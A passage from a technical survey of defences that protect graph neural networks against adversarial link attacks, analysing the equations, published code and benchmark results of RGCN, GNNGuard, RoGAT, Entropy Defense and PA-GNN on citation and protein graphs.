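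In later layers the variance does depend on links, but it has no term for disagreement between neighbours. Take two neighbours with variances of 0.1 and an average with equal weights. If both means are +5, the result has mean 5 and variance 0.05. If the means are +5 and −5, the result has mean 0 and the variance is still 0.05. A different model of the neighbourhood would capture the conflict. It would pick one neighbour at random, with probability $w_j$, and draw a value from that neighbour's distribution. The variance of such a draw is

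$$\sum_j w_jv_j+\sum_j w_j(\mu_j-\bar\mu)^2$$

where $\bar\mu$ is the weighted mean. For the agreeing pair this gives 0.1 and for the conflicting pair 25.1. RGCN's layers contain nothing like the second sum, so incompatible messages do not by themselves make a node's distribution wider.

The attention weights also weaken the signal that remains. A sender with variance $v$ adds $v\,e^{-2\gamma v}$ to the receiver's variance, before the matrix and the degree fraction are applied. With $\gamma=1$ this amount peaks at $v=0.5$ and then declines, so a very uncertain neighbour leaves the receiver with a slightly lower variance than an ordinary neighbour would. In the table, the doubtful false message adds only 0.037 to the variance, compared with 0.082 for the honest one.

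The rule for sums assumes that the neighbours' vectors are independent. Zhu and colleagues assumed this to keep the calculation tractable. But linked nodes often share neighbours, so after one round of aggregation the errors in their vectors tend to be correlated. If an attacker adds several similar false neighbours, the formula treats them as independent evidence.

### A version that aggregates from the first layer

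Code that implements RGCN need not follow equation 10. GraphWar, an independent software library, performs the steps in another order and aggregates over links in every layer, including the first. Each layer computes

$$m_j=\text{ReLU}(\mu_jW_\mu+b_\mu),\qquad s_j=\text{ReLU}(v_jW_v+b_v),\qquad a_j=e^{-\gamma s_j}$$

$$\mu_i'=\sum_{j\in N(i)}\frac{m_j\odot a_j}{\sqrt{d_id_j}},\qquad v_i'=\sum_{j\in N(i)}\frac{s_j\odot a_j\odot a_j}{d_id_j}$$

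and the first layer uses the node features as both $\mu_j$ and $v_j$. The vectors $b_\mu$ and $b_v$ are trained constants that the paper's equations lack, and ReLU takes the place of ELU for the means. The library's GraphWar model class builds the whole network from such layers, with 32 hidden units and $\gamma=1$ by default.

With this change, a new link can alter the second layer's weights even when the trained parameters are fixed, because those weights depend on the aggregated variance. The first layer's weights still depend on features alone. The changed two-layer network also collects messages from two steps away, as a GCN does. A two-layer RGCN that follows the paper's pseudo-code aggregates only once, so an influence attack on a trained network could reach the target only through its neighbours' degree fractions.

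In GraphWar's version, a false link changes the variance, but not because the link is false. In the earlier example of the neural-networks paper with three honest neighbours, every $d$ is 4. If $s_j\odot a_j\odot a_j$ has the same value $c$ for every sender, the paper's variance is $0.25c$. A false link to a theory paper that had one link before raises it to $0.257c$, while a false link to a theory paper that had 49 lowers it to $0.194c$. The change depends on the sender's degree, and would be the same if the new neighbour were an honest neural-networks paper with that degree.

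### Experiments by Zhu and colleagues

Zhu and colleagues compared RGCN with a GCN and a GAT on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, using 20 labelled papers per topic and averaging ten runs. On the clean graphs, RGCN classified 82.8%, 71.2% and 79.1% of the test papers correctly, within 1.3 points of both other models on each dataset. Its weights and random sampling therefore do little harm to accuracy when nobody attacks the graph. When the researchers added random links before training, RGCN was the most accurate of the three.

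For the targeted attacks, they chose every test paper with more than ten links, except on Pubmed, where they chose a random tenth of such papers. They reasoned that an attacker wants to stay unnoticed and that nodes with many links are usually worth more. The choice also makes the test easier for the defence. A target with 11 genuine links still has a genuine majority after an attacker adds five false ones, whereas the average Cora paper has only four links before the attack.

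One of the attacks was RL-S2V, a direct evasion attack. *DeepRobust* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020), the manual of a software library for attacks and defences, describes it as a sequence of decisions. The attacker may change a fixed number of links and uses Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning method, to find which changes alter the target's predicted class, with only queries to the model to go on. With up to ten changes per target, RGCN stayed more accurate than the GCN and the GAT on all three graphs.

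It is hard to attribute that result to variances absorbing the attack. RL-S2V does not change the trained parameters, so if the experiment followed equation 10, no attention weight could have changed in response to the attack. RGCN's lead would then have to come from something else in the design. The weights, fixed in advance by the features, might suit these attacks, or the random sampling might make training less sensitive to small changes. The KL term's pull on extreme means could also help, as could using one round of aggregation instead of a GCN's two.

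The researchers also ran Nettack as a poisoning attack, retraining each model on the altered graph. Under the direct version, every model lost accuracy quickly, and the published curves stop at five changes because accuracy beyond that was too low to be useful. RGCN remained more accurate than the other two models on all three graphs. The influence version did less damage, and RGCN was again the most accurate.

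To support their explanation, Zhu and colleagues plotted the average first-layer variance of the attacked nodes under direct Nettack. It rose with the number of changed links on all three graphs. Retraining may account for this, since it alters $W_v^{(0)}$. The experimental code may also have aggregated over links in the first layer. If so, false neighbours with few links could raise the variance even if the model detected no conflict. The researchers mention similar patterns "in other cases". If those cases included RL-S2V, their code cannot have followed equation 10, because nothing in the equation changes under that attack.

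The rise would also lower a weight only slightly. The plotted averages all lie between 0.14 and 0.26. With $\gamma=1$, an increase across that whole range would lower a weight from 0.87 to 0.77, far less than the reduction that rescued the worked example. Some messages may have shrunk much more, because an average over nodes and dimensions can hide a few much larger values.

The researchers tested the weights more directly by varying $\gamma$ on Cora, with random links added up to half the number of genuine ones. Values of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 all gave higher accuracy than $\gamma=0$, and the advantage grew with the number of random links. Setting $\gamma$ too high reduced accuracy, probably because the network then also blocked messages on genuine links. The weights evidently help against random noise, which affects labelled and unlabelled nodes alike, so the network has a chance to learn during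 training which features go with unreliable messages. It has no such chance when an attack directly targets one test node. The researchers also varied $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, but report those results only for clean Cora, where moderate values improved accuracy and large ones reduced it.

### A later test with larger budgets

Zhang and Zitnik tested RGCN, under the name RobustGCN, as a rival defence in their GNNGuard paper. The table compares its accuracy with that of an undefended GCN under three poisoning attacks. In the influence attack, Nettack changed the links of five of the target's neighbours, with a budget for each equal to that neighbour's degree. The global attack used Metattack with a budget of 20% of all links.

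| Graph | Direct: GCN | Direct: RGCN | Influence: GCN | Influence: RGCN | Global: GCN | Global: RGCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.250 | 0.215 | 0.410 | 0.605 | 0.578 | 0.571 |
| Citeseer | 0.175 | 0.230 | 0.435 | 0.575 | 0.601 | 0.583 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 0.235 | 0.245 | 0.545 | 0.620 | 0.410 | 0.436 |
| Proteins | 0.215 | 0.315 | 0.475 | 0.565 | 0.487 | 0.528 |

Under the direct attack on Cora, RGCN did slightly worse than no defence. The gap of 0.035 is between one and two of the 40 targets, so it doesn't show that RGCN is harmful, but there is no sign of protection either. On the protein graph, RGCN gained ten points but still misclassified more than two-thirds of the targets. Zhang and Zitnik suggest that the Gaussian layer may not be able to absorb large effects when all the false links are close to one target. A simpler explanation, based on the equations, is that the false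 neighbours are genuine nodes with ordinary features.

RGCN did much better against influence attacks, gaining between 7.5 and 19.5 points. This fits the aim of keeping an attacked node from passing on its damage, because an influence attack leaves the target's own links intact and has to reach it through neighbours that the attacker has tampered with. Under the global attack the differences were small, with RGCN slightly behind the GCN on the two smaller citation graphs and ahead on the other two. Zhang and Zitnik also ran a direct attack on an artificial graph in which a node's class depends on its role in the local pattern of links, not on its neighbours' classes. RGCN scored 0.525 and an undefended GCN scored 0.385.

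Some of these figures may be less stable than three decimal places suggest. Zhang and Zitnik list RGCN once for each base model they tested, although it is a standalone model. In the direct-attack results for Citeseer, it scores 0.230 in four of those rows and 0.350 in the fifth. Under the global attack on Cora, it scores 0.571 four times and 0.659 once. The reason for the differences is unclear.

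The two papers disagree less than their headline results suggest, because their direct attacks differed greatly in strength. Zhu and colleagues attacked nodes with more than ten links and reported results for at most five changes. Zhang and Zitnik allowed as many changes as the target had links and did not restrict their targets to well-connected nodes. Their 40 targets were the ten nodes that the model had classified correctly with the largest margin, the ten with the smallest, and 20 chosen at random. They also trained on 10% of the nodes instead of 20 per class, used smaller versions of Cora and Citeseer, and ran the RGCN code from DeepRobust. Any of these differences could have affected the results, but the number of changes allowed probably matters most, since Zhang and Zitnik's limit let false links match or outnumber the real ones.

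None of these attacks took the variance weights into account. An attacker who knew of them could look for false neighbours with low variance, the case in which the defence fails in the worked example. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) later tested RGCN with attacks designed for it. Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Zhang and Zitnik report a targeted attack on RGCN with $\gamma$ set to zero, a test that would separate the effect of the variance weights from the rest of the design.

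## How can a link be judged by the likeness of its two ends?

Zhang and Zitnik's defence, GNNGuard, scores each link by comparing the vectors of the two nodes it joins, whereas RGCN scores the sender of a message. With GNNGuard, a theory paper's message can therefore have a large weight when sent to another theory paper and a small one when sent to a neural-networks paper.

Judging a link by the likeness of its ends relies on the fact that known attacks mostly join unlike nodes. Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2020) counted the links in Cora before and after Metattack had changed 25% of them. Links between papers on the same topic rose by about 1%, while links between papers on different topics more than doubled. A GAT's accuracy fell from 84% to 55%. The Jaccard filter relies on the same pattern but is applied only once, before training. GNNGuard recalculates its weights in every layer and can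 be added to most message-passing models.

### From likeness to weight

In each layer, GNNGuard computes the cosine similarity between the current vectors of two linked nodes:

$$s_{ij}=\frac{h_i\cdot h_j}{\|h_i\|\,\|h_j\|}$$

The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they have the same proportions and 0 if they have no non-zero entry in common. The first layer compares the nodes' features. If two papers contain 10 and 12 of the listed words and share 4 of them, their cosine is $4/\sqrt{10\cdot 12}$, or 0.37. Later layers compare the hidden vectors produced by earlier rounds of aggregation, so two papers with few words in common can score well because their neighbours are alike. But if a false neighbour's message got through the first layer, it has already moved the target's hidden vector towards that neighbour's.

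The next step turns the cosines into weights:

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{s_{ij}}{\sum_{k\in N^*(i)}s_{ik}}\cdot\frac{n_i}{n_i+1}\quad(j\neq i),\qquad \alpha_{ii}=\frac{1}{n_i+1}$$

$N^*(i)$ is the set of neighbours of $i$, excluding $i$ itself, and $n_i$ is the number of them with a non-zero cosine. Node $i$ needs a separate rule because its cosine with itself is always 1, so Zhang and Zitnik give it the share it would have in a plain average.

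For example, a target node might have two honest neighbours, with cosine similarities to it of 0.8 and 0.6, and a false neighbour with a similarity of 0.1. The neighbours share three-quarters of the weight in proportion to these similarities, so they get 0.40, 0.30 and 0.05, and the target itself gets the remaining 0.25. If the honest messages are 0.6 and 0.5, the false one is −2.0 and the target's own is 0.1, a plain average gives −0.20 and the wrong class, while the weighted sum gives +0.315 and the right one.

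Dividing by the sum discards the absolute size of the cosines. If a target's only neighbours are three false ones, each with a cosine of 0.1, each gets a weight of 0.25. Three honest neighbours with cosines of 0.8 would get the same weight. An attacker who also deletes honest links pushes the target towards this case, as with the softmax in a GAT.

GNNGuard therefore also prunes links, which means setting some weights to zero. Each node normalises over its own neighbourhood, so a link has one weight at each end, $\alpha_{ij}$ and $\alpha_{ji}$. The pruning rule combines them with two trained numbers, $w_1$ and $w_2$, and removes the link if

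$$\sigma(w_1\alpha_{ij}+w_2\alpha_{ji})<P_0$$

Zhang and Zitnik set $P_0$ to 0.5. If $\sigma$ is the usual logistic function, which is below 0.5 exactly when its input is negative, only the ratio of the two weights matters. The formula then treats a link with weights of 0.05 and 0.05 like one with weights of 0.40 and 0.40. A constant term inside the brackets would fix this, but the formula has none.

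Heavy pruning in one layer can make training unstable. To smooth the changes, GNNGuard mixes each layer's weights with those of the layer before, which Zhang and Zitnik call layer-wise graph memory:

$$\omega_{ij}^{(l)}=\beta\,\omega_{ij}^{(l-1)}+(1-\beta)\,\hat\alpha_{ij}^{(l)}$$

Here $\hat\alpha$ is the weight after pruning, and $\beta$ is a trained number between 0 and 1 (fixed at 0 in the first layer). With $\beta=0.4$, a false link that had a weight of 0.05 in the first layer still has a weight of 0.02 in the second, even if pruning sets its $\hat\alpha$ to 0 there. The model multiplies each message by $\omega_{ij}$ and leaves the rest of the layer unchanged. The extra running time grows linearly with the number of links.

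### What the published code computes

The published code departs from these formulas. According to Mujkanovic and colleagues, who rebuilt the defence from that code, the learned pruning is switched off and a fixed cut-off does the removing. The code works in this order:

1. It sets every cosine below 0.1 to zero.
2. It divides the remaining cosines around each node by their sum.
3. It adds the self-weight, which is 1 divided by one more than the number of remaining neighbours, and replaces each non-zero entry $x$ with $e^x$.
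4. It mixes the result with the previous layer's weights, using a trained parameter.

The weights then go through the GCN's normalisation. Training does not adjust the first three steps directly, because the code leaves them out of the gradient calculation. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore classify GNNGuard as a rule-based defence.

The exponential changes the weights considerably. The table repeats the example with both versions. The figures for the code were calculated from Mujkanovic and colleagues' description and are shares of the row total before smoothing and the final normalisation. The last column shows the effect of lowering the false neighbour's cosine from 0.10 to 0.09.

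| Sender | Message | Paper's formula | Code, false cosine 0.10 | Code, false cosine 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest neighbour, cosine 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Honest neighbour, cosine 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| False neighbour | −2.0 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Target itself | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Weighted sum | | +0.32 | −0.04 | +0.42 |

At a cosine of 0.10, the false neighbour passes the cut-off and gets 19% of the weight, not far below the 25% of a plain average, and the target gets the wrong class. At 0.09, the cut-off removes the false neighbour. Most of the protection in this example therefore comes from the cut-off rather than the graded weights.

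After the second step every entry lies between 0 and 1, so its exponential lies between 1 and 2.72. Before the final normalisation, no surviving neighbour can count more than 2.72 times as much as another, however different their cosines are. The difference in weight also shrinks as the number of neighbours grows. If a target has ten honest neighbours with cosines of 0.8 and a false one with 0.1, each honest neighbour counts only 9% more than the false one.

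In the first layer, the code acts much like a stricter Jaccard filter. Papers with 10 and 12 words have a cosine of 0.09 if they share one word and 0.18 if they share two. A false neighbour of this kind therefore needs two shared words instead of one to pass the cut-off, and it then gets nearly full weight. If every neighbour falls below the cut-off, the node keeps only its own message.

### How GNNGuard did in tests

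Zhang and Zitnik used the four graphs and the 40 targets per graph already described, with an attack budget equal to each target's number of links. They added GNNGuard to five graph neural networks: the GCN, the GAT, GIN, JK-Net and GraphSAINT. They compared it with rival defences including GNN-SVD, which rebuilds the table of links from its broadest patterns and drops the fine detail. For the GCN, accuracy under the direct Nettack attack was as follows.

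| Graph | No defence | Jaccard filter | GNN-SVD | GNNGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.250 | 0.525 | 0.475 | 0.705 |
| Citeseer | 0.175 | 0.435 | 0.615 | 0.720 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 0.235 | 0.305 | 0.370 | 0.425 |
| Proteins | 0.215 | 0.340 | 0.395 | 0.430 |

GNNGuard had the highest accuracy in all 20 combinations of model and graph, beating the best rival in each by an average of 15.3 points. Zhang and Zitnik conclude that it restores accuracy to about the level before the attack. On Citeseer, the GCN with GNNGuard reached 72.0% under attack, compared with 72.1% without an attack. But accuracy on the targets started at 100%, so the attack still succeeded on 28% of them.

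The results on the other two graphs are much weaker. Zhang and Zitnik turned the protein task into ten balanced yes-or-no questions, so random guessing would score about 0.5. GNNGuard scored below that with every base model. On ogbn-arxiv it ranged from 0.375 with GraphSAINT to 0.640 with GIN. These two graphs have continuous features, whereas the features in Cora and Citeseer record which words occur. Two papers can easily have no words in common, but the cosine between dense lists of numbers may separate real links from false ones less sharply.

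The influence attack was easier to resist. With GNNGuard, the GCN rose from 0.410 to 0.665 on Cora and from 0.435 to 0.745 on Citeseer. Against Metattack, the benefit depended on the size of the attack. With 5% of Cora's links changed, GNNGuard raised the GCN's accuracy only from 0.771 to 0.776. At 15% the gain was from 0.651 to 0.739, and at 25% from 0.531 to 0.729. (The defended model did slightly better at 25% than at 20%, where it scored 0.714, so differences of a point or two are probably noise.)

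Metattack reduced accuracy less on the larger graphs, so the defence had less to recover. With 20% of ogbn-arxiv's links changed, GNNGuard raised the GCN's accuracy from 0.410 to 0.444. Zhang and Zitnik state that GNNGuard beat the rival defences in 19 of 20 combinations under this attack, but their full table shows it ahead in 17. On clean graphs, adding GNNGuard changed accuracy by at most 1.6 points.

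To find out which parts matter, they removed the pruning or the memory and repeated the direct attack on ogbn-arxiv.

| Version | GCN | GAT | GIN | JK-Net | GraphSAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete GNNGuard | 0.425 | 0.520 | 0.640 | 0.635 | 0.375 |
| Memory removed | 0.405 | 0.475 | 0.610 | 0.625 | 0.360 |
| Pruning removed | 0.350 | 0.315 | 0.540 | 0.565 | 0.305 |
| Undefended | 0.235 | 0.210 | 0.315 | 0.335 | 0.245 |

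Removing the pruning lowered accuracy by 7 to 20.5 points. Removing the memory lowered it by 1 to 4.5 points, and since one target out of 40 accounts for 2.5 points, the memory's benefit is hard to distinguish from chance. Weighting without pruning still improved accuracy by 6 to 23 points over no defence, more than the example might suggest. It is unclear whether the "pruning" in this test was the learned rule or the cut-off at 0.1.

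Zhang and Zitnik also examined one paper on internet technology with four genuine citation links. A GIN model trained on the clean graph gave the correct topic a probability of 0.536. Nettack then added four links to papers on artificial intelligence, and the retrained model predicted that topic instead. Retraining with GNNGuard on the same attacked graph restored the correct prediction, with a probability of 0.489.

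Independent tests have since supported the main result. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, GNNGuard was the best defence on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed when attackers changed one link per target. Averaged over seven attacks, it misclassified 5.0% of targets under evasion and 5.9% under poisoning. Under Nettack poisoning on Cora, it misclassified 7.5% of targets, compared with 33.5% for an undefended GCN. Most of the attacks were transfer attacks, and none was aimed at GNNGuard's own rule.

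The usual choice of 40 targets also includes too few nodes with many links, according to the benchmark paper. The benchmark uses 50 targets per experiment, including ten with the most links and ten with the fewest. Undefended models misclassified only 5% to 28% of the most-linked group. The older tests therefore probably overstate how badly an undefended model does, and so how much a defence could improve on it.

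### When unlike nodes belong together

Judging a link by the likeness of its two ends assumes that honest neighbours look alike. The homophily ratio $h$, the fraction of links that join nodes of the same class, is one way to measure whether they do. In Cora, $h$ is about 0.80. If links were independent of class, it would be about $1/C$ in a graph with $C$ equally large classes. In some graphs $h$ is lower still. For example, predators in a food web are mostly linked to their prey, and a species whose neighbours are all prey is probably a predator. Removing links between unlike nodes would discard this evidence.

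Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, worked out when harmful links join unlike nodes. Their proofs assume a simplified two-layer network without non-linear steps, identical features for all nodes of a class, and the same fraction $h$ of same-class neighbours for every node. The attacker changes one link after training. On homophilous graphs, such a change can harm the target only if it increases heterophily, either by adding an unlike neighbour or by removing a like one. This gives similarity rules a sound basis on those graphs, although not every change that increases heterophily does harm.

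On heterophilous graphs the answer depends on how many links the two nodes have. Let $d$ be the target's number of links and $d_a$ that of the node at the other end. If $d$ is at most $C-2$, the harmful changes are again those that increase heterophily. If $d$ is larger, they reverse once

$$d_a\ \geq\ \frac{(d+2)(C-1)}{d-C+2}$$

provided that $h$ is low enough. With five classes and a target with ten links, the other node needs at least seven. If it has 20, the reversal happens for $h$ below about 0.08. The attacker then does harm by linking the target to a node of its own class. In this model the two nodes have identical features, so their cosine is 1. GNNGuard would give the false link the highest weight around the target and mark down the honest ones.

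*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* reports that GNNGuard removed every link on Chameleon, a heterophilous graph with 2,277 nodes. It then misclassified 0% of its targets under every attack, because a structural attack cannot change a prediction that uses no links, and the model had classified all the targets correctly before the attack. The score does not measure any accuracy the model lost by ignoring the graph.

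Zhang and Zitnik had foreseen part of this problem and proposed that, for some heterophilous graphs, the cosine should compare graphlet degree vectors instead of the nodes' own vectors. Graphlet degree vectors count how often a node occupies each position in small patterns of links, such as the corner of a triangle or the centre of a star. This measure treats two nodes as alike if they play similar structural roles, whatever their features.

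The GNNGuard paper tests this on the artificial graphs already mentioned, rings with small house-shaped patterns attached. Each graph had 1,000 nodes, 3,200 links, six classes and no node features. A direct Nettack attack reduced the GCN's accuracy from 0.834 to 0.385, and GNNGuard brought it back to 0.715. The highest accuracy with GNNGuard was 0.775, for GIN, compared with 0.450 when GIN was attacked undefended.

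This evidence covers only one special kind of heterophily. The classes were defined by structural role, so a measure of structural role was bound to suit them. On a real graph, the defender would have to know beforehand which kind of likeness matters. Graphlet counts are also computed from the links, which a poisoning attacker can change, whereas a structural attack leaves features fixed. *The Heterophilic Graph Learning Handbook* (2024) lists GNNGuard among the defences that work on heterophilous graphs, but the supporting experiments used only these artificial graphs.

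Later work has mostly looked for protection that doesn't depend on recognising unlike neighbours. Zhu, Jin and colleagues recommend separating a node's own vector from the average of its neighbours' vectors. A GCN mixes the two in one sum, so a node's own share shrinks as its number of links grows. In the simplest separate version, a layer computes

$$\big((1-a)\cdot\text{mean of the neighbours}+a\cdot\text{own vector}\big)\,W$$

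with a fixed share $a$. A structural attack can't alter the node's own features, so this part of the input stays clean. They prove that, if $h$ exceeds $1/C$ and $a$ is larger than the share a plain average would give, a harmful change raises the attacker's loss by less than in the plain average. In their experiments, models with this design did better under attack than models without it, by up to 40% on homophilous graphs and 49% on heterophilous ones. Adding an explicit defence helped further.

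The later benchmark offers some support. GraphSAGE, which keeps the two vectors apart, resisted attacks best among the four undefended models. Nettack poisoning made it misclassify 48% of targets on the three homophilous graphs, averaged over budgets of one to five links, compared with 53% to 57% for the others. The advantage is modest, but it doesn't require discarding any links.

The *Handbook* also describes a method that keeps the preference for similar neighbours but changes the graph to fit it. Its designers attribute the weakness of GCNs on heterophilous graphs to a structural shift, in which links in the test data follow a different pattern from those in the training data. Their method learns a second, hidden set of links between similar nodes, and the GCN aggregates over those links. It no longer uses the original neighbours as direct evidence, but it can still use patterns in the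 original graph to decide which nodes to link.

### RoGAT: link weights that change during training

Zhou and colleagues apply the likeness rule to a GAT. Their model, RoGAT, keeps the GAT's learned attention weight and multiplies it by a second weight $\bar A_{ij}$ for the link. At the start, $\bar A_{ij}$ is 1 for every link in the attacked graph. Training then adjusts the link weights and the features $\bar X$ to make the following sum small:

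$$\|A-\bar A\|^2+c_1\|X-\bar X\|^2+\frac{c_2}{2}\sum_{i,j}\bar A_{ij}\,\|\bar x_i-\bar x_j\|^2+c_3\,\mathcal L$$

The first two terms keep the link weights and features close to the original graph. The third penalises each link according to the distance between the features at its ends, which lowers the weight of links between unlike nodes. $\mathcal L$ is the GAT's classification loss. The method cycles through a small step on the link weights, a small step on the features and ten rounds of ordinary training.

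If the features stay fixed and $c_2=1$, then with Zhou and colleagues' step size of 0.01 and ten outer rounds, the weight of a link between papers with 10 and 12 words, 4 of them shared, would fall from 1 to 0.36. If these papers shared no words, it would fall to 0. Unlike cosine similarity, the distance also depends on the length of the word lists. Two papers with 40 words each, 30 of them shared, have a cosine similarity of 0.75, but the weight of their link would fall to 0.09.

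RoGAT differs from GNNGuard in two further ways. Like RGCN, it doesn't rescale the combined weights to add up to one, so a node with only doubtful neighbours receives little from any of them. It also changes the features, making those of linked nodes more similar. This removes noise on genuine links, but a false link that keeps much of its weight will shift the target's features towards the wrong class.

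When Metattack changed 25% of the links, RoGAT classified 79.0% of Cora's test papers correctly, against 54.8% for a plain GAT, and 73.2% of Citeseer's, against 61.9%. The next best method in these two tests was Pro-GNN, a slower method that learns a cleaned-up graph, with 69.7% on Cora and 69.0% on Citeseer. RoGAT and the GAT performed almost equally on the clean graphs.

Zhou and colleagues then switched off each kind of adjustment in turn on Cora. Under the 25% attack, the model scored 60.4% without adjusted links and 74.6% without adjusted features, so most of the robustness comes from the link weights. On the clean graph, removing the feature adjustment hurt more, lowering the score from 84.6% to 77.4%. Down-weighting links evidently removes some useful evidence, and the cleaner features make up for it. Zhou and colleagues also found that the average weight of false links fell steadily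 during training relative to that of genuine ones.

Zhou and colleagues also tested RoGAT on Polblogs, a graph of political blogs without node features, where likeness is hard to measure. With 5% of links changed, RoGAT scored 79.2%, below the plain GAT's 83.7% and GNN-SVD's 89.1%. It beat both only when 15% or more of the links were changed. They left heterophilous graphs for future work.

Nettack was a weaker attack here, changing one to five links on each target node, all of which had more than ten. Under this attack, RoGAT was about level with Pro-GNN on both Cora and Citeseer, and it beat a GCN by about 10 points on Cora and about 20 on Citeseer.

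### Entropy Defense: restoring links as well as removing them

GNNGuard and RoGAT can only weaken existing links. They cannot replace a genuine link that the attacker deleted, which may be half the evidence for a node with two links. Lai and Zhou (2025), in *Entropy defense-by-restore*, extend GNNGuard with a step that adds links. They present the method, Entropy Defense, as protection for weather-monitoring networks but tested it only on citation graphs.

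The method begins with a second measure of likeness, based on the number of links that a node and each of its neighbours have. If a node has four links and its neighbours have 1, 4, 3 and 5, the five numbers add up to 17. Dividing each number by the total and sorting the results gives the list 5/17, 4/17, 4/17, 3/17, 1/17. The method compares two such lists by adding the Kullback–Leibler divergences in both directions, using only as many entries as the shorter list has. A node with two links whose list is 4/8, 2/8, 2/8 differs from the first node by 0.11. Dividing each difference by the largest in the graph and subtracting the result from 1 gives a structural similarity between 0 and 1.

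For each node, the method adds up its structural similarity to all its neighbours. It then gives new links to the nodes with the lowest totals, in a proportion that the user sets. Because the method uses a sum and not an average, nodes with few links nearly always come first. Lai and Zhou intend this, since such nodes are the easiest to attack. Their equations do not specify how the method chooses the other end of a new link. Lai and Zhou warn that it may join nodes with similar structure but different features, and they rely on the pruning step to remove such mistakes.

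That step keeps GNNGuard's learned pruning score but adds a condition, which the formula and the text describe differently. In the formula, the method removes a link only if it fails both the feature test and the structural test, so a false link between quite dissimilar papers survives if the two have similar numbers of links around them. In the text, the method keeps only links that pass both tests, which would remove that false link.

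Lai and Zhou repeated GNNGuard's direct attack with 40 targets per graph.

| Graph | GCN: GNNGuard | GCN: Entropy Defense | JK-Net: GNNGuard | JK-Net: Entropy Defense | GIN: GNNGuard | GIN: Entropy Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.708 | 0.744 | 0.702 | 0.731 | 0.647 | 0.681 |
| Citeseer | 0.746 | 0.770 | 0.775 | 0.759 | 0.758 | 0.725 |
| Cora-ML | 0.694 | 0.723 | 0.314 | 0.563 | 0.364 | 0.512 |
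| ogbn-arxiv | 0.435 | 0.494 | 0.641 | 0.696 | 0.638 | 0.676 |

Entropy Defense did better than GNNGuard in ten of the twelve comparisons, but mostly by only one or two targets. The gains were larger with JK-Net and GIN on Cora-ML, where GNNGuard hardly improved on an undefended model (0.312 and 0.330). With GIN, however, GNN-SVD beat both defences, reaching 0.580. Under the influence attack, Entropy Defense beat GNNGuard in eight of nine comparisons, again mostly by small margins. It also did better against Metattack on all three smaller graphs.

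The main reason to add links is to protect nodes that have few of them. *Mitigating the Structural Bias in Graph Adversarial Defenses* (2025) reports that existing defences protect such nodes less well than others. Its proposed defence removes links between dissimilar nodes throughout the graph, but adds links to similar nodes only for nodes that have few.

Lai and Zhou tested this by attacking a graph with Nettack and then deleting one further link at random from each of 30 nodes. Among nodes with one or two links, Entropy Defense scored 0.710 on Cora and GNNGuard scored 0.610. The scores were closer on Citeseer, at 0.669 and 0.630, and on Cora-ML, at 0.749 and 0.738. Among nodes with three or more links, Entropy Defense still scored higher on Cora, but the two were about level on Citeseer and GNNGuard was slightly better on Cora-ML. Entropy Defense is designed to repair deleted links, so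 this test favours it more than an attack that only adds links would.

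## Can a network learn whom to distrust from known attacks or from its own doubts?

GNNGuard and RoGAT apply a preset rule that links between dissimilar nodes are suspect. A network could learn its own rule if training showed it which links were false, but nobody has that information for a poisoned graph. In *Transferring Robustness for Graph Neural Network Against Poisoning Attacks*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2019) instead train their model, PA-GNN, on clean graphs from the same field, to which the defender has added false links. UAG needs no examples of false links. It measures how unsure a network is about each node and lowers the weights of links around nodes with high uncertainty.

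### A penalty on planted links

PA-GNN computes its attention weights like a GAT, by applying a softmax to raw scores $e_{ij}$. The new part is in the training loss. Metattack adds false links to each clean graph, so the defender can average the raw scores of genuine and false links separately, over all layers. The loss rewards a gap between the two averages:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{cls}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{dist}},\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{dist}}=-\min\big(\eta,\ \bar e_{\text{genuine}}-\bar e_{\text{false}}\big)$$

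$\mathcal L_{\text{cls}}$ is the usual classification loss and $\lambda$ sets the importance of the penalty. The reward stops growing once the gap reaches the margin $\eta$. Tang and colleagues also considered simply minimising the scores of false links, but report that this makes the scores unstable and training hard to finish.

Suppose three genuine links score 1.8, 1.5 and 1.2, two false ones score 1.4 and 1.0, and $\eta$ is 2. The averages are 1.5 and 1.2, so $\mathcal L_{\text{dist}}$ is −0.3. If a node has three genuine neighbours and one false one, and each link scores its group's average, the false neighbour gets 20% of the weight. Training then pushes the averages apart until the gap reaches 2, at which point the false neighbour gets 4%.

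In their experiments, Tang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1 and $\eta$ to 100, but the gap on a poisoned graph was far below 100. Genuine links averaged 4.76 and false ones 3.86, which would give the false neighbour in the example 12% of the weight. Without the penalty, false links averaged slightly higher than genuine ones (12.80 against 12.63), and the same neighbour would get 28%.

These averages may overstate how well PA-GNN recognises false links. As in a GAT, the raw score adds a term for the receiving node to a term for the neighbour. If attackers favour certain kinds of node, training can widen the gap between the average scores of genuine and false links by lowering the receiving node's term, which lowers every score around that node. For example, an attacked node might have three genuine links and one false one, each scoring 1, while an untouched node has four genuine links, each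 scoring 4. The gap is 1.71, which lowers the loss, but the softmax still gives the false link 25% of the weight at the attacked node. A penalty on the weights after the softmax would avoid this problem.

### Carrying the skill to a poisoned graph

The defender cannot apply the penalty to the poisoned graph because nobody knows which of its links are false. PA-GNN therefore has to learn from the clean graphs to give false links less attention, and keep that ability while adapting to the poisoned one. With ordinary pre-training, the network might lose this ability, so Tang and colleagues use meta-learning, which looks for starting parameters that work well *after* a few steps of further training.

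Each round works as follows:

1. For every clean graph with planted links, the method splits the labelled nodes at random into a support set and a query set.
2. Starting from the shared parameters $\theta$, it takes five gradient steps on the support set, using the full loss. This gives each graph $i$ its own adapted parameters $\theta_i'$.
3. It measures the loss of each $\theta_i'$ on that graph's query set, and changes $\theta$ to reduce the sum of these losses.

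When the rounds are over, the model trains on the poisoned graph with the classification loss alone.

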